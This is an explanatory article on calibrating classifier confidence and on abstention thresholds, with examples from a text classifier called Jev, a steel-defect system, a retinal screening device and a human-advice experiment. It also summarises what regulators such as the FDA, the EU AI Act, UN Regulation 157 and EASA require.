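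Jev's probabilities were too high on average and too close to 50%. Across 16 yes-or-no questions, the mean probability of "yes" was 4.8%, while the true share was 2.7%. Adding up the probabilities to estimate how many crashes involved these factors would overcount by about 80%. Rafe and Das fitted a curve relating Jev's log-odds to the outcomes. Its slope was 1.63, where 1 would be ideal, so the evidence justified more extreme probabilities than Jev gave. The pooled calibration error was 0.023, and recalibrating on some of the human labels cut it to 0.007 on the rest.

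Rounding caused some of the error. Jev reported probabilities in steps of 0.01, with a minimum of 1% for yes-or-no questions. For facts rarer than that, even a perfect ranking can't produce calibrated probabilities. For mentioning a pregnancy, 0.12% of descriptions got a probability above 0.5, but the average probability was 1.18%, and 80% of that average came from descriptions at the minimum. Applying a threshold removes these small probabilities, which are included when all the probabilities are summed.

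Jev had the opposite problem in the test of banking messages, where it was overconfident. Islam, a data engineer at Verne, had it sort 1,232 customer messages into 77 categories. It was right 79.5% of the time, with an average confidence of 88.1%. Answers with a confidence of 1.0 were right 97.5% of the time, but those between 0.6 and 0.7 were right only 44% of the time. This is one company's test on one public dataset, so it's weaker evidence than the crash study. Still, both tests used version 1.13 of Jev, and their results suggest that a single correction won't suit every task.

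Molas (2026), in *Jev can't be calibrated*, argues that this is unavoidable. Two companies that send Jev the same message get the same probability, even if their customers differ, so the probabilities may be right for one company and wrong for the other. The argument is a little too strong, because a model that reported the exact chance of each answer given everything in the message would be calibrated for both companies if that chance were the same at both, however their messages differed. Real models are at best calibrated on average over many kinds of input, so a company that used a sign reader only at night, when it is right less often, could find it overconfident. Molas's advice to treat the outputs as scores and recalibrate them on your own labelled examples is sound.

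### How many cases go to people?

A classifier's coverage, the share of cases it answers itself, determines how much work it saves. *RobustDefect-LLM* (Düşünmez and Gümüşkaya, 2026) describes a system that sorts photographs of steel surfaces into six types of defect and recommends accepting, reworking or rejecting the part. It sends a photograph to a person if confidence is below 0.90 or if the top two probabilities are less than 0.10 apart. The second condition has no effect, because when the top probability is at least 0.90, the next can be at most 0.10, so the two are always at least 0.80 apart.

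The classifier was right on 268 of 270 test photographs. But the confidence rule sent 237 of the 270 to human reviewers and left 33 for the system, a coverage of 12%. Both errors were among the 237, so reviewers would have to check about 118 photographs for each error they caught. This factory would do better to accept every answer unless an error costs more than about 118 times as much as a review, at least while its photographs resemble the test set.

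The system made no mistakes on the 33 photographs it handled alone, but a sample that small is consistent with an error rate of up to 10.6%. For all 270 photographs, the researchers' 95% interval for accuracy starts at 98.15%, which corresponds to an error rate of at most 1.85%. Because the threshold left so few photographs to the system, the evidence for the accuracy of its automatic decisions is weaker than the evidence for the classifier as a whole.

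Such low coverage is a sign of severe underconfidence. With 88% of answers below 0.90, average confidence can't exceed 0.912, so it is at least 8 points below the classifier's accuracy. A calibrated classifier with the same accuracy would have an average confidence of 0.993. Since confidence can't be above 1, at most 7.4% of its answers could fall below 0.90, and the same threshold would send no more than 20 of the 270 photographs to people.

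For a factory that inspects 10,000 parts a day and spends 30 seconds on each review, this is the difference between 73 hours of review a day and about 6. At 73 hours, the factory needs nearly as many inspectors as it would with no classifier. Düşünmez and Gümüşkaya fixed both thresholds in advance and recommend resetting them on representative data before production. They also found accuracy fell to 88% on mildly degraded images and below 40% on badly degraded ones, so a threshold chosen on clean photographs could let through many more errors in a dusty factory.

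Islam set the threshold from labelled data instead. With a target of 95% correct among the automatic answers, about 58% to 60% of the banking messages could be answered without a person. Jev was much less accurate on its task than the steel classifier was on its own, but it would have saved a much larger share of the work.

When the answer of interest is rare, coverage of all cases is a poor guide to staffing, because a model that always answers "no" has full coverage and few errors. Rafe and Das therefore consider only the descriptions that Jev flags, and calculate what share of them people must read so that 90% of the final flags are right:

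| Fact in the description | Precision | Recall | Share of flags to review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal involved | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0% |
| Witness cited | 0.84 | 0.91 | 19% |
| Seat belt not worn | 0.29 | 1.00 | 64% |
| Wrong-way driving | 0.42 | 0.68 | 72% |
| Vehicle defect | 0.96 | 0.54 | 0% |
| All 16 questions together | 0.90 | 0.91 | 1% |

An agency that planned for the combined figure of 1% would have far too few reviewers for wrong-way driving. In the row for vehicle defects, Jev's flags are reliable enough to need no review, but it misses 46% of the descriptions that mention a defect. To find those, the agency would also have to sample descriptions that Jev didn't flag.

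A model that rarely abstains needs separate checks when each of its decisions affects the next input. Shin, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Decision Time from Decision Quality in the Real-Time Gap*, trained a small model to play a shooting game by imitating a script that could read the enemies' exact positions. When the model played, it disagreed with the script in 22.7% of the situations it reached. The researchers think its early mistakes led it into situations that never occurred in the script's games. Training it on situations from its own play, labelled with the script's choices, reduced the disagreement to 14.9%. A team that measures agreement only on the script's games can therefore overestimate how often the model can safely act alone.

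### Where abstained cases go

Abstaining helps only if whatever handles the case next does better than the classifier would have done. At a threshold of 0.9, the road-sign classifier withholds 400 of 1,000 answers, and 130 of those would have been wrong. If people label the 400 images with an error rate of $e$, the whole system makes

$$30 + 400e$$

errors. With $e = 0.10$ the total is 70, less than half of the 160 errors the classifier would make alone. With $e = 0.325$ there is no improvement. The error rate has to be measured on withheld images, because these are harder than average for the classifier and may be harder for people too.

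A reviewer also needs labels that the classifier doesn't have. The steel classifier has no class for a flawless surface, so it assigns one of six defects to every photograph, and "accept" means only that the defect is minor. A reviewer limited to the same six labels couldn't correct a photograph of a flawless surface that was labeled as defective.

Sending difficult cases to a slower model is cheaper than sending them to a person, and can work well if the slower model's strengths differ from Jev's. Rafe and Das ran two large language models on the descriptions that people had labelled. Between them, the two models reached an F1 of 0.88 for unworn seat belts, where Jev had 0.45, and 0.99 for vehicle defects, where Jev had 0.69. Neither exceeded 0.80 for wrong-way driving, so a person would still need to review many of those cases. The slower model can also only correct the cases it receives.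 If Jev gives a description a 2% chance of mentioning a defect, a rule that passes on only probabilities between 0.3 and 0.7 won't send it, even if the description does mention one.

No threshold on Jev's output solves every case. In 6.2% of Islam's banking messages, Jev gave the correct category a probability of exactly 0, so offering its second choice to a customer or reviewer wouldn't help. For those messages, the next model or person has to consider all 77 categories.

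A fallback can also be too slow to use. Shin and colleagues simulated a conveyor belt on which each decision had to arrive within 400 milliseconds. The better decision-maker lost its advantage once delays exceeded that deadline. A factory that passes uncertain parts to a slower model must either get each answer before the part reaches the sorting gate or divert the part to a holding area.

Returning a broader label can avoid handing a case to a person. In the steel system, crazing, inclusions and pitted surfaces all lead to rework. Suppose the classifier gives crazing 0.50 and pitted surface 0.45. The photograph goes to a person because neither defect reaches the threshold, even though the probability that the part needs rework is at least 0.95. If the threshold applied to the probability of the action instead of the defect, the system would settle this case automatically. As with any broader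 label, the smaller probabilities would have to be accurate, and the repair team would have to work without knowing the exact defect.

The last option is a safe default, an action that is acceptable whatever the correct label is. Holding a steel part for an hour is usually harmless. A car that is unsure about an object can slow down, but stopping in a motorway lane creates a new danger. A mail filter has no default that is safe for every message, because delivering an uncertain one may let in an attack and blocking it may lose something important.

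### How people respond to an AI that abstains

If the classifier only advises, its effect also depends on whether people follow the advice, and abstaining can change that. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a preregistered experiment with 455 participants. Each made eight financial decisions, such as choosing a credit card or a retirement plan, and chose an answer before seeing any advice. Every problem had two good answers and at least two worse ones.

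One group received AI advice on all eight problems. The researchers told the other group that the AI would advise only when its input was likely to help. For this group, the AI gave no advice on two problems chosen at random from the third to the sixth. On the last two problems, both groups got advice that recommended a good answer different from the participant's own. Wolczynski and colleagues counted how often people switched to it:

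| Participants | AI always advised | AI sometimes abstained |
|---|---|---|
| Top 30% in self-rated financial skill | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Everyone else | 73.4% | 68.1% |

The two groups' responses differed by a statistically significant amount, but the fall among people who rated themselves lower was not significant by itself in the main analysis. That group was about three times as large as the other, so the two changes nearly cancel, and an average over all participants would have suggested that abstention had no effect.

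The researchers' explanation is that confident people find it tiring to keep weighing advice against their own judgment, and abstention gives them fewer recommendations to weigh. Their measurements of mental effort fit this. But confident participants may have reacted to needless disagreement rather than to constant advice. On the two problems where one group got no advice, the other group's AI recommended the alternative good answer whatever the participant had chosen. The design also can't separate the effect of missing advice from the effect of being told that the AI was selective.

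The advice in the experiment was always sound, but a real classifier is sometimes wrong. If abstention makes people trust the remaining advice more, they may also accept more of its errors. The "experts" in the experiment were the 115 participants who rated their own skills highest, so the result may not apply to radiologists or engineers. A company that plans to add abstention should measure the accuracy of people's final decisions, separately for experienced and inexperienced users.

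### A medical system that can decline to answer

Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) measured coverage and error for a medical device in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices*. The device, IDx-DR, examines photographs of the retina for eye disease caused by diabetes, without a doctor interpreting the images. It first checks image quality and returns no diagnosis if the photographs are too poor. The trial enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites.

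The device gave a result for 96.1% of the participants in the analysis. Among them, it detected 87.2% of the people with disease and correctly cleared 90.7% of the people without it. In a clinic where 200 of every 1,000 people with usable photographs had the disease, it would miss about 26 cases and raise about 74 false alarms, a selective risk of 10%. The number of missed cases matters more than the total number of errors, because a false alarm leads to an eye examination while a missed case may go untreated until the next screening.

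High coverage was possible because the device abstains when a photograph is unusable, not whenever a diagnosis is borderline. A patient without a usable photograph still needs an examination, so the clinic must be able to retake the photograph or refer the patient to an eye specialist.

### What regulators ask for

The trial had to show sensitivity above 85% and specificity above 82.5%, targets that applied only to this trial. The US Food and Drug Administration's rule for this type of device, 21 CFR 886.1100, requires clinical evidence of sensitivity, specificity and predictive values but sets no minimum confidence or coverage.

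The EU AI Act takes a similar approach. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, which their makers must declare in the instructions for use. Article 14 requires that the people overseeing a system can override its output or stop it, and that they are aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. A reviewer who sees 235 correct suggestions out of 237, as in the steel test, could easily develop that habit. The Act sets no confidence threshold for any system, but it does require, with some exceptions, that at least two qualified people confirm a match from a remote biometric identification system before anyone acts on it.

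UN Regulation No. 157 on automated lane keeping requires a car to begin a manoeuvre that minimises risk if the driver doesn't respond to a request to take control. The manoeuvre normally can't begin until at least 10 seconds after the request, so the car must keep driving safely during that time, however unsure its classifiers are. The regulation doesn't set a confidence level below which the car must make the request.

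A pilot can't simply stop mid-flight when a machine learning system becomes unreliable, so they need a procedure for continuing without it. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 concept paper on machine learning asks applicants to monitor whether inputs stay within the conditions they designed the system for and whether outputs stay within specified performance limits. It also asks them to tell users how to respond to alerts from this monitoring. Applicants set the limits themselves and must justify them for the particular aircraft function.
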